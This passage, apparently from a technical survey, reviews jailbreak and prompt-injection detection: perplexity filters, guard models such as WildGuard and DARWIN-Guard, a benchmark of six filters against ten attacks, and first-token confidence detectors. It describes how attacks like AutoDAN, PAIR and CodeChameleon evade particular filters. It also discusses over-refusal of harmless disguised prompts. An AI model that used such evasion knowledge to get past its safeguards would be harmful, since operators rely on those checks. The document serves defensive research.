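The classifier also missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set. These were in ordinary language, and their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts. In 2023 this gap may have seemed tolerable, since handwritten jailbreaks were limited in number and operators could block the known ones. It became more serious once programs could write readable jailbreaks too.

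### When the attack reads like prose

There was some early evidence that programs would struggle to produce prompts that were both likely text and effective attacks. When Jain and colleagues made GCG optimise for likely text as well as compliance, its prompts passed the plain filter far more easily than the windowed one, and the attack became much less effective. They added that better search methods might change this result.

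Gradient AutoDAN, which writes its suffix from left to right and favours likely tokens, changed this later the same year. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack against a filter that used Vicuna-13B to score only the suffix. Ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt therefore could not dilute the score, an advantage that a real filter would not have. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 normal user prompts.

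GCG's suffixes were far above this threshold, with perplexities from about 8,600 to 616,000 depending on the model they targeted. Gradient AutoDAN's suffixes had a perplexity of 12 for Vicuna, about a tenth of the median for normal prompts, and 42 and 63 for the other two models tested. Because the attack's perplexity was lower than that of most harmless text, a threshold low enough to bring its success rate under 60% would have flagged more than 90% of normal prompts.

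Prompts that look readable overall may still contain odd passages, though. Genetic AutoDAN had a reputation for low perplexity, but Mura and colleagues point out that earlier work averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, most of which is a long, fluent template. They instead measured it over a sliding window of ten tokens and set the threshold to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. This filter easily detected most of the older automated attacks in their comparison, including those with long templates, but it was poor at distinguishing plain harmful requests from harmless text. It was also much weaker against their own attack, which produces short, natural prompts.

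Some of the success against long templates may be due to their length, because a filter that keeps the highest score has more chances to find a high one in a longer prompt. Suppose each ten-token window of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the windows were independent, a prompt of 20 tokens would set off the filter about 1% of the time, and one of 500 tokens about 39% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but users who paste in long documents could still get many more false alarms than a test on short instructions suggests.

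Google DeepMind found a similar divide between readable and unreadable attacks when it tested a perplexity filter on its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is not the attacker. In these tests, the attacker used hidden text to try to make Gemini send them the user's passport number, and the filter checked the retrieved email.

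Three programs generated the hidden text. Beam Search produces random-looking tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic produce natural language. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search texts on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the texts from the other two programs. 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, so the samples were probably small.

On Gemini 2.0, the filter barely helped even against the unreadable attack. The most successful Beam Search text worked in 97.8% of test cases, and the most successful TAP text in 99.8%, although nobody had adapted these texts to the filter. This is consistent with the earlier result, which measured the share of all attack texts that the filter detects. The test on Gemini 2.0 considers only the text that did best with the filter in place, which matters because an attacker needs only one text that gets through.

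### What the filter is still good for

A perplexity filter takes very little computation to run. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Shi and colleagues note that a chatbot's operator may need no extra computation at all, because the model already computes token probabilities as it processes the text. The filter catches most people who paste in an unmodified GCG suffix, even if the suffix works on many requests.

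The filter may also increase the computing an attack needs. Jain and colleagues argue that this is valuable in itself, because searching for text that defeats a model already takes a great deal of computing. Their argument is fair for GCG but less convincing for attackers in general, since PAIR and TAP generate fluent prompts with few queries and no access to the model's weights.

False alarms are the main reason not to use the filter to block prompts outright. Jain and colleagues call dropping one in ten harmless queries untenable. Even at a much lower false-alarm rate, most alarms will be false when attacks are rare. The researchers suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help identify malicious users. Code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity, so a coding assistant would need a different threshold from a general chatbot, or a second check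 that handles such text well.

Knowing which part of the prompt is suspicious would help with this second check. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes labelling individual tokens based on how unlikely each one is and what surrounds it. An operator could then separate a suspected suffix from the request and send only the request to a harm detector.

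A language model can also paraphrase the flagged prompt, which usually removes the suffix. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt, flagged or not. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for direct requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for direct requests. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, which is a good reason to paraphrase only flagged prompts.

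Paraphrasing hardly helped Alpaca, an open model that already complied with 95% of direct harmful requests. GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time before paraphrasing and 88% after it. Once paraphrasing removes the suffix, the prompt is a direct harmful request again, and only a model that refuses it or a detector that recognises the harm can stop it.

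## WildGuard: one classifier trained on both kinds of prompt

A guard model is meant to recognise a harmful request however someone words it. To make one, a developer takes an ordinary language model, usually a small one, and collects prompts that people or a larger model have labelled as harmful or harmless. Each training example consists of an instruction that defines harm, a prompt x and the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

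$$\mathcal L=-\log p(y\mid \text{instruction},\,x)$$

averaged over all the examples. GCG minimises a loss of the same form, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt. After training, the operator gives the guard model a new prompt, and it writes a label.

WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues released in 2024, uses this approach with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and a chatbot's response together, then labels whether each is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

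The loss does not constrain which features of the text the model uses. If nearly all the harmful examples are short, open requests, the model can reach a low loss by learning how such requests are usually worded. It may then flag the parcel request when it is stated plainly but miss the same request inside a page of fiction.

### Early guard models on plain and disguised requests

Rao and colleagues measured this weakness with WildGuardTest, a set of about 1,700 prompts that people had labelled. Some are plain and some are in jailbreak style, which the literature often calls "adversarial", and both groups contain harmful and harmless prompts. The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

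$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Unlike F2, it gives the two equal weight. The scores below are percentages.

| Classifier | F1, jailbreak-style prompts | F1, plain prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 32.6 | 70.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 46.1 | 85.6 | 39.5 |
| Aegis-Guard (stricter version) | 74.5 | 82.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4, instructed to classify | 81.6 | 93.4 | 11.8 |
| WildGuard | 85.5 | 91.7 | 6.2 |

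An F1 of 32.6 is very low. If Llama Guard raised no false alarms, that score would mean it missed about 80% of the harmful jailbreak-style prompts. A program that flagged every prompt would score 66.7 if half of them were harmful, and 40 if a quarter were.

The likely cause is that the early guard models had few disguised requests to learn from. The evidence is indirect, because Meta did not release Llama Guard's training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a companion paper to WildGuard, examined three publicly available safety datasets of the time and found about two jailbreak tactics per prompt, compared with more than six in successful jailbreaks by real chatbot users.

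The underlying language model does not explain the difference. Llama Guard started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and when Rao and colleagues trained that model on WildGuard's data, it scored 85.5 on jailbreak-style prompts and 92.9 on plain ones. Llama Guard may score low partly because it defines harm differently from WildGuardTest, which uses WildGuard's definition. But that should lower its scores on both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't easily explain the 38-point gap between them.

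### Collecting tactics from real users

Rao and colleagues needed thousands of disguised requests with reliable labels to train on. They generated the requests with WildTeaming, the program the companion paper is named after. The program collects tactics from people's own jailbreaks and then combines them automatically.

The collection began with two public sets of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers kept single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. They ran those prompts on a model with only light safety training and kept the ones whose answers Llama Guard judged harmful. This step was meant to remove undisguised prompts, and it left about 16,850.

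The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They used GPT-4 on the full set to separate the underlying request in each prompt from the tactics around it and to describe any tactic not yet on the list. This produced 105,438 entries, and merging those with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct tactics. These tactics include tricks of style, formatting, genre and invented context.

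Nobody had asked these users to attack anything, so the collection is some evidence of what people try outside research. Their prompts contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 4.6 in prompts that PAIR generated. The sample is biased, though, because it leaves out jailbreaks that failed on the test model and those whose harmful answers Llama Guard did not recognise.

WildTeaming writes a new jailbreak by drawing a few tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain request. Two small classifiers discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The remaining prompts are fluent. Successful ones had an average perplexity of about 8 to 9 when scored with Vicuna-7B, so a perplexity filter would be of little use against them.

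This method suits training data because each rewritten prompt takes its label from the plain request. If the rewrite keeps the request's meaning, nobody has to judge again whether it is harmful. The program also doesn't have to search against a target model for each prompt, which makes large datasets practical. Two examples are WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 prompts and responses for training chatbots to refuse, and WildGuardMix, which contains WildGuard's training and test data.

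### Why harmless prompts need a disguise too

WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts, in both plain and jailbreak wording. For the plain harmful prompts, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of narrow topics in 13 risk categories and had it write requests on each topic. For the plain harmless ones, GPT-4 wrote questions that look alarming or touch on a sensitive subject, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. These questions discourage the classifier from treating certain words as proof of harm. The researchers then used WildTeaming to rewrite both groups in jailbreak style.

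The disguised harmless prompts are easy to overlook, since no attacker would send one. Suppose a training set has 100 plain harmless prompts, 100 plain harmful ones and 100 disguised harmful ones. The rule "a disguised prompt is harmful" is correct for every disguised prompt in the set, so a classifier can rely on it without identifying the request under the disguise. If we add 100 disguised harmless prompts, the rule is correct for only half of the disguised prompts, and the classifier has to use the request itself to tell them apart.

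To test the effect on chatbots, WildTeaming trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak, then gave it new jailbreak-style prompts.

| Safety training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and jailbreak-style | 0.2% | 54.4% |
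| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on harmful prompts alone produced a chatbot that refused more than half of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style. The same training gave the best result in the middle column, so it would have ranked first in a test without those requests. Training on plain prompts alone gave little protection against jailbreaks.

The model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts complied with 20.8% of direct HarmBench requests, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on all four kinds. A model apparently needs examples of both disguised and open requests to refuse both reliably.

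### How much the disguised prompts helped WildGuard

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without the synthetic jailbreak-style prompts, both harmful and harmless. Its F1 fell from 85.5 to 77.1 on jailbreak-style prompts, but only from 91.7 to 90.7 on plain prompts. The synthetic data therefore mainly improved detection of jailbreak-style prompts, and it didn't make WildGuard worse at detecting direct requests.

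Even without the synthetic jailbreaks, WildGuard scored far above Llama Guard 2's 46.1. Those jailbreaks can explain only about 8 points of the full model's 39-point lead. WildGuard also trained on prompts from real users and prompts written by paid annotators, but leaving out either source lowered its score on jailbreak-style prompts by only about one point. The sources may partly substitute for one another, and some of the lead probably comes from training and testing with the same definition of harm.

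Leaving out the synthetic plain prompts slightly raised both scores on WildGuardTest, to 85.7 and 93.4, but lowered F1 on HarmBench's requests from 98.9 to 79.3. Someone who tested only on WildGuardTest might have concluded that the plain prompts were useless.

A more serious limit of the 85.5 score is that the jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest also come from WildTeaming. The score therefore measures how well the classifier handles new prompts from a familiar method. It does not predict performance on a GCG suffix or a request scrambled inside program code.

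The same limit applies to a test of WildGuard as a filter. Rao and colleagues used it to check both the prompts and the responses of Tulu-2, an open chatbot, and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever it found harm in either. They tested 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in jailbreak style. The filter cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4% and caused one wrongful refusal. Llama Guard 2 only reduced attack success to 53.1%. The stricter Aegis-Guard reduced it to 12.4%, but the system then refused 16% of the harmless prompts. Aegis-Guard's small gap in F1 therefore came with many false alarms.

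Training the chatbot on WildJailbreak worked about as well as adding the filter, with an attack success rate of 2.3%. Using both lowered the rate to 0.7%. The filter is the practical choice for an operator who can't retrain the chatbot.

The gap between plain and jailbreak-style prompts remained when the classifiers checked responses. WildGuard's F1 for detecting harmful responses was 81.5 with plain prompts and 68.4 with jailbreak-style ones, while GPT-4 scored 81.3 and 73.6. Responses to jailbreaks often keep the story or role-play from the prompt, which could make the harm harder to recognise. The two groups may also contain different shares of harmful responses, which would affect F1 even if a classifier were equally good at both.

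### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

Newer guard models train on more data, but their combined scores on WildGuardTest have hardly changed. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on 1.19 million examples in many languages. The data includes pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with nearly the same sentence structure, for much the same reason that WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts in disguise.

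Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial". To find such cases, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then labelled as controversial the examples that the two classified differently. An operator can treat controversial prompts as unsafe or as safe. The largest version has an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuardTest when they are treated as unsafe, the same as WildGuard, and 85.6 when they are treated as safe. Meta's newer Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 score 76.4 and 73.0.

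Part of the difficulty is that the policies define unsafe input differently. Qwen3Guard's definition includes any explicit attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. The role-play request for a soup recipe could count as unsafe under that policy, while WildGuardTest would label it harmless. People also agreed only moderately on WildGuardTest's labels, so it may be hard for any classifier to score much above 90.

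Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tried to improve a guard model's decisions by having it reason first. Their model, ARBITER, writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then gives a label and, for unsafe prompts, lists the words that led to that label.

This creates a problem in training. The reasoning can take up to 88 tokens and the label only one or so, and an ordinary loss averages over all of them, so the label accounts for about 1% of it. Islam and colleagues instead average the loss within each part of the output and then add the parts with weights, in simplified form

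$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\mathcal L_{\text{explanation}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{reasoning}}+\dots$$

The new loss gives the label ten times as much weight as all the reasoning together. On WildGuardTest, the reasoning model had an F1 of 84.0 with ordinary training and 88.9 with the new loss. A version that did no reasoning had 88.0 with ordinary training, so reasoning helped only with the new loss, and then by about one point. Reasoning also made the classifier ten times slower, at 0.66 seconds per prompt.

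ARBITER's average over three training runs was 89.1. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, it had a recall of 96.2% and a false-positive rate of 7.6%. AprielGuard, another recent guard model, had nearly the same recall but a false-positive rate of 31%. Their F1 scores differ much less, at 97.6 for ARBITER and 96 for AprielGuard, because the test set has about eight harmful prompts for every harmless one. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 94.

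Islam and colleagues describe WildJailbreak as outside ARBITER's training domain. That seems generous, since the version they tested was trained on WildGuardMix, whose jailbreak-style prompts come from the same program as WildJailbreak. A version trained only on AEGIS2.0, a separate safety dataset, is a better test of transfer, and its F1 of 84.2 on WildGuardTest is respectable.

### Training against an attacker that changes

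WildGuardMix is a fixed collection, so a guard model trained on it learns the disguises of one period. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, generate new disguises during training. Their guard model, DARWIN-Guard, starts from Qwen3Guard. An attacking program with a growing list of disguises rewrites each training prompt until the guard model mislabels it or the program runs out of attempts. The guard model then trains on the last rewrite $\tilde x$ and on the original prompt x, both with the original label y:

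$$\mathcal L=-\log p(y\mid\tilde x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The second term is there to preserve performance on plain prompts. The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, as WildTeaming does.

DARWIN-Guard's average recall across nine sets of harmful prompts was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Training on a fixed set of disguised prompts gave 89.6%, and generating new prompts during training with an unchanging list of 200 disguises gave 92.5%, so much of the improvement did not depend on a changing attacker.

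Most of the improvement was on disguised requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.2% of HarmBench's requests but only 31.2% of prompts from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% and 80.4% respectively, and DARWIN-Guard flagged 99.0% and 95.2%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 66 points with Llama Guard 3 to 4 with DARWIN-Guard, though the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different requests.

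Qi and colleagues also left some families of attacks out of training. An early version of DARWIN-Guard let through 54% of the harmful prompts from those families, and the final version let through 26%. Guard models with high scores on fixed tests are still vulnerable to an attacker who can keep revising the prompt.

When the researchers stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, recall went up, but false alarms rose sharply, even on plain text. The model had let through 98.8% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday practical knowledge. That share fell to 81.5%, and it was 58.2% when the training data had no harmless prompts at all. High recall is expected from a model that flags about two in five harmless questions.

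### Whether the gap has closed

The gap has narrowed from almost 40 points to about 6 on the kind of jailbreak WildTeaming generates. The papers on Qwen3Guard, ARBITER and DARWIN-Guard give only combined WildGuardTest scores for plain and jailbreak-style prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has narrowed further. The JailbreakHub results suggest that it has for well-known handwritten jailbreaks. A substantial gap remains for attack methods outside the training data.

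Guard models still raise too many false alarms to block prompts by themselves. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, ARBITER, which was trained on WildGuardMix, found 87.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones. If 100 in 1,000,000 prompts were harmful, those rates would mean about 88 true alarms and 52,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 590 would be correct.

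The false-positive rate also depends on whose definition of harm the operator uses. On AEGIS2.0, the same model flagged 38.5% of the prompts that the dataset labels safe, while a version trained on AEGIS2.0's own labels flagged 13.5%. Guard models are especially likely to flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects. On JailbreakBench's harmless requests, DARWIN-Guard did better than the other guard models in its comparison but still flagged one in five.

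## Safety filters tested against ten attacks

Researchers usually test safety filters on prompts from one or two sources, which makes it hard to tell which attacks get past which filters. Xin and colleagues tested six filters on the same harmful requests after ten different attacks had reworked them. They also tested the original requests and similar harmless ones, so the results include false alarms.

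### 417 matched pairs

The researchers merged five public datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and removed requests with nearly the same meaning. This left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

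Two of the six filters, OpenAI's Moderation API (an online classifier) and Meta's Llama Guard, look for harmful content. The paper describes the original Llama Guard but links to Llama Guard 3, so it is unclear which version the researchers used. PromptGuard, also from Meta, is a small classifier that labels text as benign, jailbreak or injection (instructions planted in material the model reads). InjecGuard is a similar classifier, trained not to rely on single trigger words. GradSafe uses gradients from Llama-2. For the sixth filter, the researchers asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, whether a text described harmful behaviour.

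Two of the ten attacks are new in this section. DeepInception uses a fixed template to put the request inside several layers of fiction. Adaptive puts the request in a handwritten template and then tries random changes to a suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure".

Each filter except GradSafe, which works only on prompts, checked both the prompt and the chatbot's response. The paper calls the recall of each check its detection rate. The pass rate is the share of cases in which neither check flagged anything. If F is 1 for a flagged text and 0 otherwise, $P_i$ is the i-th prompt and N is the number of harmful requests, it is

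$$\text{Pass}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-F(P_i)\big)\big(1-F(\text{LLM}(P_i))\big)$$

The detection rates are a safer guide than the pass rates, which are easy to misread because they include prompts that the chatbot refused. Against GPT-4o, 26% of DeepInception prompts passed both of the Moderation API's checks, but only 5% of all DeepInception prompts got a harmful answer, so most of those that passed did no harm. Some of the published pass rates are also impossible. PromptGuard flagged 99% of PAIR prompts at the input, so at most 1% could have passed, but the paper gives a pass rate of 29%.

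### Each filter's blind spots

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged before GPT-4o answered them. The paper has no results for AutoDAN or AdvPrompter on this model, and its figures for Adaptive are inconsistent, so the table covers the other seven attacks.

| Prompts | Moderation API | Llama Guard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
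| Direct harmful requests | 77 | 96 | 100 | 46 | 98 | 99 |
| PAIR | 48 | 38 | 99 | 36 | 53 | 94 |
| TAP | 64 | 63 | 100 | 24 | 79 | 97 |
| Crescendo | 76 | 95 | 100 | 46 | 97 | 98 |
| DeepInception | 73 | 88 | 100 | 54 | 15 | 99 |
| DrAttack | 48 | 66 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 96 |
| ReNeLLM | 29 | 90 | 100 | 85 | 3 | 97 |
| CodeChameleon | 10 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| Harmless counterparts | 5 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 12 | 14 |

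The Moderation API flagged 77% of direct requests but only 10% of CodeChameleon prompts, and 1% of those targeting GPT-4 Turbo. CodeChameleon scrambles the request, so a content classifier has no harmful sentence to recognise. PAIR and TAP prompts must convey the request in ordinary prose, and the API caught about half of the PAIR prompts and nearly two-thirds of the TAP prompts.

Some of the PAIR prompts that the API missed posed little risk. One asked for a drink recipe, using code names for a banned ingredient and the equipment, and GPT-4o answered with a cocktail recipe. PAIR can change a request so much that neither the prompt nor the answer is harmful.

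InjecGuard has almost the opposite pattern. It flagged every CodeChameleon prompt and 85% of ReNeLLM prompts, but only 24% of TAP prompts and 46% of direct requests. It seems to react to the text wrapped around a request rather than to the harm in it. Missing direct requests is not really a fault in an attack detector. The perfect score on CodeChameleon is harder to interpret because the harmless counterparts are all in plain wording, so the test doesn't measure how often InjecGuard would flag ordinary code.

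The filters' results on Crescendo look too good. The attack builds up over several turns, yet every filter's rate is within one percentage point of its rate on direct requests. Xin and colleagues say this is because the final harmful conversation remains detectable, but the filters may instead have received something close to the original request. Either way, an operator that checks each message separately shouldn't expect these rates.

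An attack that works well on an unprotected chatbot may be very easy to filter. The Adaptive attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 Turbo for 97% of requests, more than any other attack in the test, but the Moderation API, Llama Guard and InjecGuard each flagged all of its prompts. The Moderation API flagged a smaller share of direct requests, so Adaptive's template presumably raises the score the API assigns.

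### PromptGuard's perfect record

PromptGuard flagged nearly every attack prompt, but it also flagged every harmless counterpart. Its accuracy on the harmful and harmless requests without attacks was 50%, the same as a program that flags everything. Its detection rates in the table are therefore not evidence that it can recognise attacks.

The test set-up may partly explain PromptGuard's poor results. Xin and colleagues added its scores for "jailbreak" and "injection" and flagged a prompt if the total exceeded 0.99. The injection label is most useful for third-party content, such as web pages, where instructions to the model are out of place, but a user's prompt is normally an instruction. Using the jailbreak score alone would have been fairer. PromptGuard does not flag all text, since it flagged only 7% to 40% of GPT-4o's responses to the attacks in the table. Its developers also recommend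 further training on an application's own data.

The other filters flagged between 5% and 14% of the harmless counterparts. Most of these false alarms were on requests about physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Ordinary users ask such questions less often, so the rates on everyday traffic should be lower. Some of the labels are also debatable, since the "harmless" requests include one for instructions on remotely accessing a cash machine, which an operator might want flagged.

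### Checking the answer to an encoded request

GPT-4o has to decode a CodeChameleon prompt before it can help, and its answer is often in plain language. The Moderation API flagged 10% of these prompts and 59% of the responses to them, while Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the responses. The API also flagged more responses (57%) than prompts (29%) for ReNeLLM, which misspells or translates sensitive words.

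The API flagged far fewer responses than prompts for PAIR and TAP. It flagged 12% of responses to PAIR and 9% of responses to TAP. These rates are low partly because they include refusals, which contain nothing harmful to flag. But PAIR got harmful answers to 54% of requests, according to the study's GPT-4 judge. Even if every flagged response to PAIR was a harmful answer, the API missed more than three-quarters of those answers. They often keep the prompt's framing, such as an article or a piece of fiction, which may make the classifier less likely to flag them. The judge may also have applied a looser standard for harm than the API did.

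The API missed about half of the PAIR prompts and most of the answers, so an operator can't count on either check to make up for the other. Checking the answer helps most when the attack changes the wording of the request but not of the answer.

### How GradSafe uses an agreeing reply

GradSafe flagged 98% of direct requests and 79% of TAP prompts, but none of the CodeChameleon prompts. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how Llama-2's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely, but doesn't change them.

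The method looks only at weights that its developers identified as critical to safety. Harmful prompts tend to have similar gradients there. In simplified form, the score is

$$g(x)=\nabla_w\big[-\log p_w(\text{Sure}\mid x)\big],\qquad s(x)=\frac{g(x)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert}$$

where w stands for the selected weights and $g_{\text{harm}}$ for the typical gradient of a harmful prompt. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Xin and colleagues flagged prompts with a score above 0.25.

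If someone asks Llama-2 for the fraudulent parcel message, the model tends to refuse, so making "Sure" more likely would mean weakening the refusal. A request for a soup recipe gives it no refusal to weaken, so the gradient is different. This would explain why GradSafe can catch fluent attacks. If Llama-2 still detects a harmful request inside TAP's invented situation, the gradient should resemble that of the direct request, however natural the prose is.

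Lv and colleagues found that Llama-2 can work out the meaning of most CodeChameleon requests, but an encoded prompt probably doesn't trigger the tendency to refuse by the first word of the reply, where GradSafe takes its measurement. The prompt also asks the model to complete a piece of code, so whether the reply begins with "Sure" may have little to do with whether the model would comply. Xin and colleagues similarly attribute GradSafe's failures to its dependence on a meaningful question paired with a reply that starts with "Sure".

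GradSafe is also too slow to check live conversations, unless a faster implementation is possible. It took about 41 seconds per sample in the tests, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

### Confidence in the first token

The first token of a chatbot's reply may help detect jailbreaks. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, found that the most likely first token often has a lower probability when the prompt is a jailbreak than when it is harmless. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), flags a prompt if this probability is too low. The model computes the probability anyway, so the check needs almost no extra computation.

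FJD makes two changes to widen the gap. It adds a short instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant", which raises the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. It then divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens, called logits, by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}(x)=\max_{v}\ \frac{e^{z_v(a,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u(a,x)/\tau}}$$

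Here a is the added instruction and $z_v$ is the logit of token v. The temperature matters because some models give their top first token a probability close to 1 for every prompt. Changing the temperature can also change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 73% with logits of 10, 9 and 1, and 79% with logits of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 62% and 58%, so the order reverses. The higher temperature gives more weight to the number of plausible alternatives.

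The changes are essential for some models. Genetic AutoDAN searches for prompts that make an agreeing reply likely, so it can make the model very confident. On Vicuna-13B, the unmodified first-token probability had an AUC of only 0.047 against this attack, because the model was nearly always more confident on the jailbreaks than on the harmless prompts. FJD had an AUC of 0.937 in the same test. Across six open models, FJD's AUC ranged from 0.747 to 0.958 on AutoDAN and from 0.805 to 0.965 on a group of handwritten jailbreaks.

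FJD beat GradSafe in all twelve of these comparisons, though four of the differences were smaller than 0.01. On Guanaco-13B, a plain perplexity filter had a higher AUC against AutoDAN than FJD did (0.770 versus 0.747), contrary to the paper's claim that FJD outperformed the baselines for every attack and model. The harmless prompts also came from general instruction and language-understanding datasets, which made the test easier than one with a harmless counterpart for each harmful request.

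FJD may well miss direct harmful requests. It treats high confidence as a sign of a harmless prompt, and a model with good safety training is likely to begin its refusal with high confidence. Missing the request would matter little if the model refuses, but FJD would also miss it if a poorly trained model confidently complied. FJD is therefore best understood as a detector of prompts that lower the model's confidence, and an operator would need another method to measure how many people openly ask for harmful help.

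On Llama-2, Chen and colleagues also found lower confidence for Cipher, an attack that has the user and the model communicate in code. This may give FJD an advantage over GradSafe on encoded prompts, since FJD doesn't depend on a particular reply such as "Sure".

### Grading a prompt from 0 to 9

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reads a model's probabilities more explicitly. It asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, with a few graded examples to set the scale. It then averages all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the grade the model writes. If the model assigns 60% to the digit 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 2, the grade is 7.1.

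SelfGrader then asks for a second grade, this time for how harmless the prompt is. With $s^{+}$ for the first grade and $s^{-}$ for the second, the final score is

$$s=\tfrac12\,s^{+}+\tfrac12\,(9-s^{-})$$

A prompt with a maliciousness grade of 7.1 and a harmlessness grade of 2.5 would score 6.8. The harmlessness question is meant to reduce false alarms. A model that tends to give high grades to anything on a sensitive subject will do so on both questions, and the two errors will partly cancel out.

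Zhang and colleagues report that SelfGrader performs well against a range of attacks, with few false alarms and low latency. They also prove a bound on the difference between its grade and the correct one, given enough good examples. However, the bound includes a term for the grading model's errors and applies only to prompts of the kind the evaluation covers, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize harmful requests disguised in new ways. Encoded prompts could be a weak point here too, because the grade comes from the first token of the output and the model can't write out a decoded version of the request first.

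SelfGrader and the o3 filter both rely on a general model's understanding of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* independently supports this approach. On its BELLS benchmark, specialised products sometimes detected almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly or encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Asking a general-purpose model whether the question was harmful worked much better. However, these models still answered some of the questions they had identified as harmful, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 and more than half for Mistral Large.

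### What it costs to run every filter

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack technique they tested. The table supports this, even without PromptGuard, because o3 flagged at least 94% of the prompts from each attack. Of the filters other than PromptGuard and o3, only InjecGuard flagged more than 39% of CodeChameleon prompts, and none flagged more than 53% of PAIR prompts. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on o3, which took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent per sample.

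The claim also concerns the best filter for each attack, but an operator doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so it would have to run several filters and act on an alarm from any of them. If PromptGuard were included, every harmless counterpart would be blocked. With the other five filters, the false-positive rate would be between 14%, which is o3's rate alone, and 43%, the sum of all five rates. It would be about 36% if the filters made their mistakes independently, but the true rate is probably lower because the same sensitive words are likely to set off several filters.

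Combining just Llama Guard and InjecGuard makes more sense. Each flagged 6% of the harmless counterparts, so together they would flag between 6% and 12%. They would catch every CodeChameleon prompt and at least 90% of ReNeLLM prompts, because each catches prompts that the other misses. But they would still miss between 26% and 62% of PAIR prompts. An operator could send the prompts that neither flags to a slower model like o3, but that would mean running the slow check on most of the traffic.

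The attacks were not tuned to any of these filters. The researchers used the published versions of the attacks, which search for prompts that work on a chatbot without a filter, and a limited query budget prevented large numbers of attempts. The detection rates also include prompts that failed. Xin and colleagues found that successful prompts against the Llama models tended to be harder to detect, so the rates for all prompts may overstate how well a filter catches successful ones. An attacker who adjusts prompts to a known filter would probably lower the detection rates further.

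## JBShield and the traces of a jailbreak in the model's activations

A harmful request that is hard to recognise in a prompt's text may still leave a clear trace in the model's activations. JBShield and several similar detectors look for that trace using directions in activation space.

### Directions in activation space

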